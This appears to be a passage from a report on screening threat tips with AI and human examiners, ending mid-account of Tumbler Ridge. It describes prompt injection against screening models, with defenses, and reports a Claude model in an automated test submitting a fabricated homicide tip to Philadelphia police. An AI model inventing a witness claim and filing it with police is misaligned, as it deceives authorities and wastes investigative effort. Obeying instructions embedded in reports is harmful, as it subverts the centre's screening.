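Computer security teams have a similar sorting problem. *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) tested models including GPT-4o and o3-mini on articles about cyberthreats, which analysts read to decide what deserves attention. The models often found more than 90% of the relevant articles but gave the right priority score only 55–60% of the time. A center would miss fewer important items if it used such a model to discard irrelevant material than if it used the model to decide what to read first. Live alerts contain much less text than these published articles. In the *CT0* study described earlier, a model given only the type of alert and a rough count ranked alerts worse than chance.

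Newer models are not always better at catching emergencies. Weilnhammer and colleagues compared an older and a newer model in each of four families. The share of emergencies caught rose by 7 percentage points in one family and 4 in another, stayed the same in the third and fell by 4 in the last. They tested each model on only 28 emergency cases, so one case changes a model's share by almost 4 points.

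*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested more recent models on questions about breathing problems. Out of 50 answers to high-risk questions, ChatGPT-5.5 understated the urgency in four, Gemini 3.5 Flash in eight and Grok 4.1 in eleven. With so few answers, the true rate for ChatGPT-5.5 could be anywhere from about 2% to 19%. None of these studies covers the stronger models that AI companies have since released.

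### Long histories, other languages and embedded instructions

Some threats become visible only across many messages. Suppose the classmate posts ten remarks, each three times as common among future attackers as among other people. One remark raises the risk from 1 in 30,000 to 1 in 10,000, still too low to justify a police visit. If the ten remarks were independent evidence, together they would put the odds at about two to one in favor of a real threat. The remarks are not independent, since someone writing a crime novel might post all ten, so the true risk would be much lower. But a screen that rates each post separately cannot detect the pattern.

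The psychiatric study sent each model a single message, so it did not test whether a model asks the right questions and revises its rating after hearing the answers. Fraile Navarro and colleagues call a test of this, using scripted follow-up answers, the most important experiment missing from research on medical triage.

There is less evidence for languages other than English. *Large Language Models for Detection of Life-Threatening Texts* mentions classifiers for threats in Urdu, but the large tests above do not compare languages. A model may not recognize much of a language's slang, and translating a report first can make an idiomatic threat look harmless. A center would have trouble measuring the problem from its own records because it might see very few real threats in a given language. If 2% of the 50 real threats in the running example arrived in one such language, the center would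 see one a year.

The writer of a report can also include instructions to the model, which security researchers call prompt injection. The model receives its criteria and the report as text, and it may follow an instruction in the report as if the center had written it. A keyword rule or an ordinary classifier has no instructions to override, though people can still word a report to fool it.

The risk is greatest when the dangerous person writes the text himself, as with social media posts or messages to a chatbot. But even on a tip line, a worried friend might paste in his posts. The triage studies above did not test for this risk.

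Developers can label the report as material to assess and scan it for instructions to the model, but neither measure is certain to work. A center can also limit the damage by not letting the model close reports on its own and by having a person review any report that seems to address the software.

### Reports written by machines

On July 18, 2026, a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's report, the company was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 invented and performed example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The instructions prohibited actions such as logging in, entering personal data and making purchases, but not submitting forms. One page described an unsolved homicide and had a tip form.

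The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area" and asked the police to get in touch, but the page didn't describe the killer. A screener would have had to compare the tip with the page to notice this, because the tip alone reads like a message from a hesitant witness.

The police website's filter marked the tip as spam, and it never reached the Real-Time Crime Center, which vets tips, according to the police statement in Reuters' *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to police website* (2026). The police learned of the tip on October 7, when Anthropic told them, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). They found it in the website's records only after that, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), and called the 81-day delay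 "unacceptable". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described the real-world impact of this and similar incidents as minimal.

The filter correctly flagged the tip, but the published accounts do not include the reason. It would be reassuring if the filter detected signs of automation, but if it reacted to vague wording or a missing name, it might also discard tips from frightened witnesses. The police found this tip in their records only because Anthropic told them to look, so other machine-written tips may have gone unnoticed in the spam folder or among the tips detectives read.

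A spam filter is also a triage step. Suppose the center in the running example has a spam filter ahead of its screening software, and the filter wrongly catches 1% of genuine reports, including 1% of real threats. It would hide about 15,000 reports a year and one real threat every two years. If the center tightened the filter until it caught 5% of both, it would hide two or three real threats a year, about as many as the screening software misses. A test of the screening software would not count these threats, because they never reach the software.

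Machine-written reports give a center a reason to tighten its filter. If they doubled reports to 3 million a year without adding real threats, the base rate would halve and, at the same specificity, false alarms would rise from 15,000 to 30,000 a year. Requiring a confirmed phone number would stop some automated reports, but it would also put off witnesses who are afraid to give their names.

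## How people perform when they review what the AI passes on

In the running example, examiners recognize 90% of the real threats the software sends them, however rare those threats are. Experiments suggest this is optimistic, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

### The low-prevalence effect

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005) that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, they missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one and 30% when one picture in a hundred did. They missed 16% when one picture in ten contained a tool.

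Trained professionals show the effect too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary workload over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers in the ordinary workload, but only 12% when they read the same 100 mammograms as a separate set, where half the cases had cancer. Three or four in every 1,000 women in ordinary screening in North America have cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. The rate is almost the same for the examiners in the running example, where about 1 in 317 of the flags they review is real.

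*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 papers. It separated two possible causes of misses, which are how well people can tell targets from everything else and how much evidence they want before they answer that a target is present (their criterion). When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence, but their ability to tell targets from everything else did not change significantly. Professionals and novices did not differ significantly.

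The average effect is probably somewhat smaller than the pooled figure, because small studies reported the largest shifts and fewer than half of the eligible results had usable data. Few of the studies used rates below 1%, so they provide little evidence about the rates that tip examiners face.

With a stricter criterion, examiners raise fewer false alarms but also miss more threats, and the drop in false alarms can hide the added misses. The table applies such a shift to the running example, using the standard bell-curve model. It assumes that the examiners' misses rise from 10% to 30% while their ability to tell threats from harmless reports stays the same.

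| Per year | Original criterion | Stricter criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Real threats passed to the police | 42.75 | 33.25 |
| False alarms passed to the police | 750 | about 120 |
| Precision | 5.4% | 21% |
| Total misses, including the software's | 7.25 | 16.75 |

The police would see the share of real threats in their referrals rise fourfold and might praise the center, even though the number of missed threats had more than doubled.

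### Competing explanations

People may miss rare targets because they stop looking sooner, as well as because they apply a stricter criterion. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, people look at fewer objects in each picture and answer "absent" faster. A leading theory includes both explanations, but *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* argues that early quitting does not explain the effect in moving displays.

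A third explanation is that someone who has pressed "absent" fifty times in a row may press it again out of habit, just as they notice the target. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* accepts this explanation in some circumstances. Fleck and Mitroff found in 2007 that the effect largely disappeared in a simple task when people could correct their last answer. In 2009, Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe tried the same remedy with more complex images, including simulated baggage, and people still missed many rare targets.

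Each explanation implies a different remedy. An undo button would fix slips of the hand, and a minimum reading time might keep people from stopping too early. Neither would help an examiner who reads the whole tip about the former classmate and decides that it is probably nothing, as nearly all the others were. Attempts to make people search more thoroughly have mostly failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including a forced delay before answering and live eye tracking that showed people where they had not looked.

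### Whether the effect applies to written reports

Nearly all of this research uses pictures, but reading a paragraph is closer to classification than to searching for a small object among many. In classification, rarity can have the opposite effect. Levari and colleagues (2018) asked people to judge whether faces were threatening and whether written research proposals were ethical. As threatening faces and unethical proposals became rarer, people began to count milder examples as threatening or unethical.

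Feedback seems to explain much of the difference. People in those classification tasks did not learn whether they were right. In the visual searches that Caruso and colleagues pooled, rarity shifted the criterion more when people learned the answer after every picture. They attribute this to people hearing "correct, nothing there" hundreds of times and learning to expect nothing.

Tip examiners seldom learn how their cases turned out, so they may suffer less from the effect than volunteers in a laboratory. The feedback they do get, though, is probably lopsided. The police may tell an examiner when they find nothing in a report the examiner forwarded, but usually nobody says anything about a report the examiner closed. After years of this, examiners could come to see forwarding as a mistake. No experiment in this literature has settled whether threat examiners drift toward forwarding or closing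 reports, so a center would have to measure its own examiners.

### Inserting test threats

Airports already try to make threats seem less rare to the screeners who check bags. Many countries require a system called Threat Image Projection, which adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a traveler's bag. When the screener spots it, the system immediately reveals that it was a test. Managers also track each screener's results, and screeners who fall below a monthly standard must take more training.

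Becker and colleagues tested whether inserting test pictures helps people find real targets. In one experiment, 32 students looked for a T or an O among similar letters, both with and without the test pictures, in either order. They found 68.0% of the real targets without the tests and 75.6% with them, and false alarms did not rise significantly. Eye tracking showed that with the tests, students looked first at letters resembling the most common test target, but did not examine more letters overall.

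The main weakness of inserting test threats is that the practice may not help examiners notice other kinds of threat. In another experiment, when every test contained the same one of two targets, people got no better at finding the other. A center that inserted only explicit threats with a named school and date might therefore make its examiners no better at noticing veiled ones. However, people did get slightly better at finding a target that appeared in only a fifth of the tests.

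Other studies are less encouraging. Wolfe's team tried seven remedies, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. The bursts also increased false alarms. In a breast-screening experiment, inserted test cases did no better than having two people check each scan, according to the full title of *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

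The extra reading is manageable. The center in the running example would need to add about 1,600 invented threats to its 15,000 flags each year to make one report in ten a threat, real or invented. At ten minutes each, reading them would take about 270 hours. In two of Becker and colleagues' experiments, people also took slightly longer to answer "absent". The difference was about a quarter of a second in the first experiment.

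Writing the tests would be harder, because examiners would soon recognize recycled text. The center would also need a reliable way to withdraw a test before anyone sent police to an invented address. Inserted test cases can also measure how many threats the whole system catches, which a later section covers.

### When the software's score sways the examiner

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a computer's output instead of checking for oneself. In threat triage, it would be most dangerous if a low score led an examiner to overlook a threat they would otherwise have noticed.

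Alberdi and colleagues (2004) studied this kind of error in mammography. Twenty readers used software that marked suspicious areas to help them judge 60 sets of mammograms, half of them with cancer. The researchers chose the cases so that the software was wrong about half of the cancers. Another 19 readers judged the same cases without the software. Readers who used the software recognized 21% of the cancers it had failed to mark, while readers who worked alone recognized 46%. The two groups took part in separate studies, so differences between the readers may explain some of the gap.

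Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists chose the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

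One precaution is to hide the AI's score until the examiner has made a decision. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Who Goes First?*, with 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to record their own findings first took no longer, but they were less likely to agree with the AI afterward, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion.

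Hiding the score therefore protects examiners from bad advice but also makes them less likely to take good advice. To address this, a center could use the score to reopen cases but never to close them. If the examiner closes the tip about the classmate and the hidden score is high, the tip goes to a second examiner, who also decides before seeing the score. The center would also have to shuffle the reports, because examiners can guess a report's score from its place in a ranked list.

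### The MASAI trial

The best-tested division of labor between AI and human readers comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read every woman's scans. In the other, software rated the scans from 1 to 10, then two radiologists read each scan rated 10 and one radiologist read each of the rest. The radiologists could see the ratings, and the software marked suspicious areas on the higher-rated scans.

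The trial's detection and workload results appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025, and its interval cancer results appeared in *The Lancet* in 2026. Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due, so they include the cancers that screening missed.

| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
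| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. The rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, is a stronger test because screening can also find slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm. That rate was 12% lower with AI, but the margin of error runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore shows that the AI procedure was not much worse at avoiding misses and may have been better, and that any automation bias did not outweigh the benefits.

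A tip center could copy the procedure for the reports that its software flags. If two examiners read all 15,000 flags in the running example, they would need 5,000 hours a year. If one examiner read every flag and a second read only the top tenth, they would need 2,750 hours, or 45% fewer.

The trial doesn't support closing reports unread, because a radiologist looked at every woman's scans and the AI decided only who got a second reading. A tip center that had a person read every report would need the nearly 150 full-time examiners that its filter is meant to make unnecessary.

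There are other reasons to doubt that the result would carry over. A missed cancer usually grows until it causes symptoms and a doctor records it, whereas a tip center may never learn that it missed a threat. Cancer was also about 200 times as common among the women in the trial as real threats are among the reports in the running example. The AI group alone had 420 known cancers. If a center with 50 real threats a year split its reports evenly between two procedures, each procedure would take about 17 years to receive 420 real threats, even if the center learned every outcome. Unlike tumors, people planning attacks can also adapt to the software.

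### Reviewers at AI companies

OpenAI's "tiny group" of reviewers cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*. One former reviewer, whom the article calls Sarah, felt as if she read people's diaries for a living.

OpenAI's priorities have also changed. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reported that when some users began losing touch with reality in long conversations, the company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or distress. OpenAI says in *Our commitment to community safety* that it acts when it detects someone trying to use its tools to plan or carry out violence, and that it may revoke the person's access.

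*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes people who read ChatGPT prompts to help improve OpenAI's models rather than to look for threats. Counting them as safety reviewers would overstate how many people are available to examine flags.

People cannot read everything of concern. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people a week. Reading one conversation per person, at ten minutes each, would take roughly 5,000 full-time reviewers. OpenAI does not claim that people read all of these conversations, and violent threats are a separate and probably much smaller category. But at this scale, the number of human reviews depends strongly on where the company sets its threshold for human review.

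A team can also be too slow even if it has enough hours to read every flag. Flags arrive irregularly, and a nearly full schedule leaves no room to catch up after a busy spell. In the simplest model of a queue, with one reviewer and random arrivals, the average wait is

wait = handling time × u / (1 − u)

where u is the share of the reviewer's time that the work takes up. With ten minutes per flag, a reviewer who is busy 80% of the time keeps flags waiting for an average of 40 minutes. At 95% the wait is more than three hours, and at 99% it is 16.5 working hours. Above 100% the backlog grows without limit.

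If reviewers take the highest-scoring flags first, the threats they reach late will mainly be those the software underrated, which most need a person to notice them.

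## How separate reports about one person were missed

The examiners described so far judge one report at a time. Before the Parkland school shooting in Florida, the Southport stabbings in England and the attempted bombing of an airliner over Detroit, officials held more than one report about the attacker. Official accounts of these cases show at which step officials lost each warning.

### Parkland: a second tip closed after the first was found

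In September 2017, a man in Mississippi told the FBI that a commenter on his YouTube video had said he was going to be "a professional school shooter". The commenter's user name was his real name, Nikolas Cruz, but the comment did not say where he lived. The FBI said in February 2018 that its staff had searched databases and could not identify him. It had closed the tip in October 2017 without knowing who he was.

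On January 5, 2018, a woman who knew Cruz called the FBI's national tip line. She described his guns, his wish to kill people and his disturbing posts, and she feared he would attack a school. In March, David Bowdich, then the FBI's acting deputy director, told the Senate that the employee who took the call had found the September tip. After consulting a supervisor, the employee closed the call as having no "lead value". Forty days after the call, Cruz killed 17 people at his former high school.

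The FBI's search found the first tip, but human reviewers then dropped the second. The two tips complemented each other because the first contained an explicit threat by someone the FBI could not find, and the second came from a person who knew him. The second tip, a call in January, warranted action even on its own. The FBI later said that under its rules, staff should have treated the call as a potential threat to life and sent it to the Miami office.

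The FBI trained its tip-scoring model on decisions like this one. If the training data included the January call with its original label, the FBI trained the model to treat such a warning as having no lead value.

### Southport: three referrals and three closures

Prevent is a UK government program meant to stop people from becoming terrorists. Teachers, doctors and others refer people to it, and the police decide whether to send each case to Channel, a panel of several agencies that arranges support. On July 29, 2024, 17-year-old Axel Rudakubana killed three girls at a children's dance class in Southport. He had been referred to Prevent three times, and the Home Office's *Prevent learning review* (2025) traces those referrals through the police case system.

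| Referral received | What the school reported | Closed | Where the police lost the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 5, 2019 | Carrying a knife to school; searching for school shootings | January 31, 2020 | They closed the case with inquiries unfinished |
| February 1, 2021 | Social media posts that worried another pupil | February 17, 2021 | The supervisor could not find the first referral, and the assessment left out its main facts |
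| April 26, 2021 | Web pages about a London attack; intense interest in the IRA, MI5 and the Israel–Palestine conflict | May 10, 2021 | They listed all three referrals but decided that the history changed nothing |

Six days after the first referral, Rudakubana went to his former school with a knife and attacked a pupil with a hockey stick. Two Prevent officers visited him in January. He told them that the school had taken his searches out of context, which the reviewer did not find credible. The officers closed the case before they had the results from his seized devices or his browsing history from the school. The software then stopped flagging the case as inactive, so it "effectively drops off the radar", in the reviewer's words. An officer checked police databases again six and twelve months later, although policy did not require it. The file does not show that anyone obtained the missing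 results.

The attacker's browsing history would have been useful, but no police force received it until after the attack. The Southport Inquiry (2026), a public inquiry that published its first report in April, found that the history showed a preoccupation with graphic injuries and proved that he had lied about his searches.

Someone created a new record for the second referral and got one letter of the person's surname wrong. The case officer knew about the first referral, but the supervisor who approved the closure could not find it. The assessment form was a bigger problem. In 2019 the officer had recorded that the person had used weapons, had a list of people he wanted to harm and had praised the Manchester Arena bombing, but the 2021 forms read "non evident at this stage" for grievances, capabilities and intent.

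The officers had all three referrals when they considered the third, so a better search would not have prevented its closure. One officer suggested that the third referral was a "knee jerk" response to earlier advice that the school could refer him again. According to the Southport Inquiry, the same officer assessed all three referrals, so the three closures were not independent opinions.

The officers focused on whether he had an extremist ideology. They repeatedly wrote that there were no "CT/DE" (counterterrorism or domestic extremism) concerns. The Home Office reviewer noted that intelligence units used a similar phrase to decide whether to store information in a particular database. Prevent officers may have read it as a judgment that the person posed no terrorism risk.

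*The Prevent Counter-Terrorism Strategy After Southport* compares the Southport case with the 2021 murders in Plymouth, where officials had also decided that the future attacker was not a terrorism risk because he lacked a clear ideology.

Other agencies closed his case too. Youth justice staff rated his risk of serious harm "medium" in March 2020 and "low" that December. According to the Southport Inquiry, they did not appear to know that he had twice said he meant to use the knives he carried. In March 2022 the police found him on a bus with a knife, and he told them he had wanted to stab someone. The two probationary constables who dealt with him knew very little of his history and did not arrest him. The inquiry concluded that if the police had properly understood that history, they would have arrested him and probably searched his home, where they would have found the seeds he had bought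 to make the poison ricin.

The inquiry's most important finding was that no agency took responsibility for the danger he posed to others. Its second phase began in September 2026 and is examining how to handle people fixated on violence (Barlow, 2026, *Families hope second phase of Southport inquiry will bring change*). In October, a witness asked for guidance so that local councils would not have to decide whether a violent person is a potential terrorist (Merrick, 2026, *Southport inquiry hears call for clearer council guidance*).

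The Children's Commissioner for England reported that at least 65% of the children whom schools and colleges referred to Prevent ended up back with education services (*Violence-fixated children referred to Prevent, and then sent back again*, 2026). That may be right for many of them, but the school then has to notice any later change and report it again.

### The airliner bomb: a father's warning weighed alone

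On December 25, 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a 23-year-old Nigerian, tried to set off a hidden bomb on a flight from Amsterdam to Detroit. The bomb did not explode. His father had warned the US embassy in Nigeria about him the month before.

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the Attempted Terrorist Attack on Northwest Airlines Flight 253* (2010) says that embassy officials passed on a parent's warning about him and recommended putting him on the No Fly List. Staff at CIA headquarters and the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC) decided they had enough information to enter him in a general database of terrorism suspects, but not enough for a watchlist. Dennis Blair, then director of national intelligence, testified that the information "did not meet the existing policy standards", according to ASIS (2010), an association of security professionals. Senators Feinstein and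 Bond, who led the committee, had first said, less precisely, that officials had "disregarded" the warning.

The father's report might have met the standard if someone had combined it with other reports, but the NCTC's watchlisting office normally processed the reports it received without looking for more. The committee listed 14 failures, which fall into six groups.

| Step | What went wrong | Failures |
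|---|---|---|
| Distribution | The CIA did not send reports to every office that needed them, and held back a key one until after the attempt | 2 |
| Search and access | One CIA division did not search other databases, another office searched too narrowly for his name, and a wrongly configured computer profile hid reports from an FBI analyst | 3 |
| Linking | Analysts at the CIA and the NCTC did not connect the reports, including some that only partly identified him | 3 |
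| Watchlisting | Officials read the standard too rigidly, did no further research, and did not nominate him on the basis of partial identification | 3 |
| Action | The State Department did not revoke his visa | 1 |
| Priorities and collection | Analysts concentrated on threats inside Yemen, and the National Security Agency did not pursue chances to learn more | 2 |

The visa failure began with a search that missed his visa. The committee thought a consular officer would probably have found it by searching for similar spellings of his name or for his passport number.

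Officials disagreed about the main cause. Blair said agencies had shared the intelligence but failed to connect it. The White House (2010) similarly blamed a failure to "identify, correlate, and fuse" the separate pieces. Saxby Chambliss and Richard Burr of the Senate Intelligence Committee replied that some of the failures were the same as before the September 11, 2001 attacks. The list supports both views, since it includes reports that analysts never received and others that they had but did not connect.

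Chambliss and Burr also described a problem with ranking threats. The NCTC's daily reports followed only the most serious ones, and no single office there examined the rest. The center relied on its analysts to link reports from memory and through complex searches that they had to fit around their daily work.

### Why closed reports stopped counting

In all three cases, officials compared a report with a standard for action, decided that it fell short and stopped working on it. Assessment of the next report then began almost from scratch. In the Southport case, officers assessed the second and third referrals without using the evidence of violence in the first file.

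A closure can also make the next report look weaker. In the running example, examiners close 95% of harmless reports but only 10% of real threats, so learning that an examiner closed a report cuts the odds of a real threat to about a tenth. That reduction is justified if the examiner checked properly. The first Southport closure deserved much less weight because officers made it before the device results and browsing history had arrived, but the later assessments still cited it as reassurance.

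The FBI can reopen old files, as it did when it reviewed closed terrorism assessments, but a busy examiner needs a prompt to do so. If the FBI's AI tools compare new tips only with open complaints, as Patel's description suggests, they would have missed the September 2017 tip about Cruz, which was already closed when the January caller phoned.

### How three weak reports add up

Each independent report about a person multiplies the odds of a real threat by its likelihood ratio, just as a flag from the software does:

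final odds = starting odds × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × ratio 3

Suppose a gun shop worker reports that the former classmate asked about buying ammunition in bulk, and a neighbor reports that he was photographing the school's doors. With the original tip, that makes three reports. Suppose also that each kind of report is eight times as common about future attackers as about other people, a ratio of eight. The last column uses the invented costs from the earlier discussion of thresholds.

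| Reports combined | Chance of a real threat | Strongest action worth its cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 30,000 | A phone call |
| One | 1 in 3,750 | A phone call |
| Two | 1 in 470 | A police visit |
| Three | 1 in 60 | Weeks of surveillance |

An examiner who judges three reports about the same person separately will make a phone call about each and close all three cases, while an examiner who combines them will send the police once the second report arrives.

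The multiplication is valid only if the reports are independent. Suppose the original tipster calls the FBI, fills in the web form and tells a school counselor, who also calls. A worried tipster might do all this whether or not the classmate is dangerous, so the second and third reports have ratios close to 1, and the risk stays near 1 in 3,750. A center that counted the reports as independent would overstate the odds by a factor of 64 and might put a harmless person under surveillance. A vengeful neighbor could cause the same error on purpose by filing three reports under different names.

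Repeated reports from one school fall in between. Teachers watch a pupil more closely after a first referral, so they will report more of what he does even if he is harmless. If this halves the ratio for the second and third reports to four, the combined risk is about 1 in 235, still more than ten times the threshold for a visit. The "knee jerk" explanation at Southport was therefore a reason to give the third referral less weight, but not to ignore it, especially since the teacher was describing new behavior.

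Reassuring evidence has to count as well. A visit that finds no weapons has a ratio below 1, and a long period without trouble may have one too. If a center adds up only the alarming reports, anyone who stays on file long enough will look dangerous.

### Linking reports to the right person

Before an examiner can combine reports, someone has to establish that they concern the same person. Statisticians call this record linkage, and Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter set out its standard mathematics in *A Theory for Record Linkage* (1969). For a tip center, the process would have five steps:

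1. Software extracts names, nicknames, account names, phone numbers, addresses and schools from each report and puts them in a standard form. A language model can do this with free text.
2. It picks out older reports that share at least one detail with the new one, such as a phone number or a similar-sounding surname, because comparing every pair would take too long.
3. It gives each matching detail a likelihood ratio, which is the chance that two reports about the same person agree on it, divided by the chance that reports about two strangers do.
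4. It multiplies the ratios, accepts the near-certain matches, rejects the unlikely ones and sends the rest to an examiner.
5. It collects the matched reports into one history, which an examiner or a model then assesses as a whole.

Suppose the center in the running example has two years of old reports, 3 million in total, and exactly one is about the former classmate.

| Detail | Agreement if same person | Agreement if strangers | Ratio |
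|---|---|---|---|
| First name | 90% | 1 in 200 | 180 |
| Surname | 90% | 1 in 2,000 | 1,800 |
| Town | 80% | 1 in 500 | 400 |

Before any comparison, the chance that a given old report is about him is about 1 in 3 million. If the first name and surname match, the chance rises only to about 10%, because seven or eight other people in the file probably share his full name. If the town matches too, the chance is about 98%.

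If the software treats a surname with one wrong letter as a different name, the ratio for that detail falls from 1,800 to about 0.1, and the chance of a match falls from 98% to about 0.2%. A better system gives partial credit for near matches. If surnames one letter apart are 50 times as common in pairs of reports about the same person as in pairs about different people, the chance of a match is slightly above 50%, and an examiner can check the reports.

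The two misspellings in the Southport case each differed from the correct surname by one letter and from each other by two. A search for the third record's spelling that allowed one wrong letter would have found the first record but not the second. The Home Office reviewer recommended checking whether the prompts on the data-entry screens were good enough and, if not, writing a manual for entering names and dates of birth. Accurate entry would help, but a tip center also receives names from strangers who have only heard them spoken.

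The software can also make the opposite error and merge reports about two different people. This can give a harmless man a stranger's violent history, and in the example above, each wrongly attached report makes him look eight times as dangerous. Brothers at one address are easy to confuse, and so are people with common names. Errors can also spread. If one report shares a phone number with a second, and the second shares an address with a third, the software may combine all three even though the first and third have nothing in common. Examiners should therefore be able to see why the software joined two reports and to separate them.

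Account names are often more distinctive than real names, but people share accounts, open new ones and imitate others. AI companies face this problem when they ban someone, as OpenAI did before the 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

Linking also requires the center to keep closed reports, nearly all of which concern harmless people. Over five years, the center in the running example would accumulate 7.5 million reports, only about 250 of them real threats. Deleting reports sooner would intrude less on people's privacy but would lose links between reports. If the police had erased Prevent records a year after closing them, officers would have lost the first Southport referral before the third arrived. If the police keep such records for many years, a complaint about a 13-year-old could affect how they treat him as an adult. Teachers who know this may be slower to refer a child.

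A center can reduce the harm by hiding closed reports from staff unless a new report matches, setting a date to delete them, and marking reports that turned out to be false or malicious. It could also let people challenge what it holds about them, although many will never know that anyone reported them.

### What inquiries leave out

An inquiry starts with an attack and works back through the warnings. Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) distinguishes "signals", the clues that pointed to the Japanese attack of 1941, from "noise", the mass of irrelevant or misleading information around them. American officials had plenty of signals, but these became easy to pick out only after the attack.

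The Senate Intelligence Committee acknowledged this in its report on the airliner bomb. Officials had told the committee that the relevant intelligence was among "thousands of other intelligence reports" and that other threats had seemed more pressing. A counterterrorism officer involved in the Southport case told the Southport Inquiry (2025) that a "high volume caseload" made individual matters hard to recall.

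Knowing the outcome also changes how likely it seems to have been. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who did not know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. Groups told that one of the other outcomes had happened also rated that outcome more likely. The outcome people heard also affected which facts in the description they judged relevant.

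The Southport reviewer, who knew about the attack, concluded that the police should have sent Rudakubana to Channel after the first referral. That may be right, but the reviewer called part of this judgment "highly subjective" and could not interview the officers. A fairer test would be to give experienced officers the 2019 file, mixed with similar files and without the outcomes, and count how many would send him to Channel.

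Closing a case before the device results arrived was a mistake whether or not an attack followed, and so was writing that a boy with a recorded assault showed no capability for violence. A supervisor could have found both errors in 2021. It is less certain what would have happened if such cases had been handled properly. The Southport Inquiry thought it "highly likely" that proper arrangements from December 2019 would have prevented the attack. An intelligence panel that studied the airliner bomb and the 2009 Fort Hood shooting said only that the missed opportunities "could have increased the odds" of detection, according to FAS's *Intelligence Lessons from the 2009 Fort Hood Shooting*.

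Inquiries also cover a selected group of cases. The Home Office commissioned its learning review because police had already dealt with Rudakubana through Prevent. An attacker whom nobody had reported would not have prompted such a review, and neither would someone with three referrals who never hurt anyone. These reviews can show that some attackers had repeated referrals, but calculating a likelihood ratio also requires knowing what share of harmless people had them.

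The Home Office recorded 6,287 Prevent referrals in England and Wales in the year to March 2020, 4,915 the next year and 6,406 the year after. Rudakubana's three referrals were among these 17,608. The totals do not show how many other people were referred three times. When the learning review was written, the Home Office could not have found out from the police case system, because it had no access to referrals that the police closed at this stage.

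Suppose 150 people had three referrals and he was the only one who went on to attack. The risk for each of them would then have been about 1 in 150, high enough to justify a careful second look at them all. But detaining them all would have locked up 149 people who attacked nobody. The 1 in 150 figure is also probably too high, since the period was chosen because it included an attacker.

Inquiries and the publicity around them also change what people report. Prevent referrals rose by 27% to 8,778 in the year to March 2025, which included the Southport attack and the trial. The government now requires a senior officer to approve the closure of repeat referrals. That should catch some errors like those of 2021, but senior officers will need time to read each person's whole history, and they will have more of these cases to review.

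## When an AI company should tell the police about a user

In the Parkland and Southport cases, other people had warned the authorities. Before the 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, OpenAI staff reviewed the future attacker's ChatGPT account, which contained warning signs, and decided not to tell the police.

### Tumbler Ridge

In a letter to Canada's AI minister dated February 26, 2026, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system detected the account in June 2025. Staff then reviewed it to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the case to the police. They banned the account but did not refer the case, because they did not find "credible and imminent planning", the company's standard for a referral.

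The letter does not mention any disagreement. According to *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (2026), a policy brief the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy wrote two weeks after the attack, the software flagged the conversations several times that June. Employees debated whether to tell Canadian police, and company leaders decided the case fell short of the standard.

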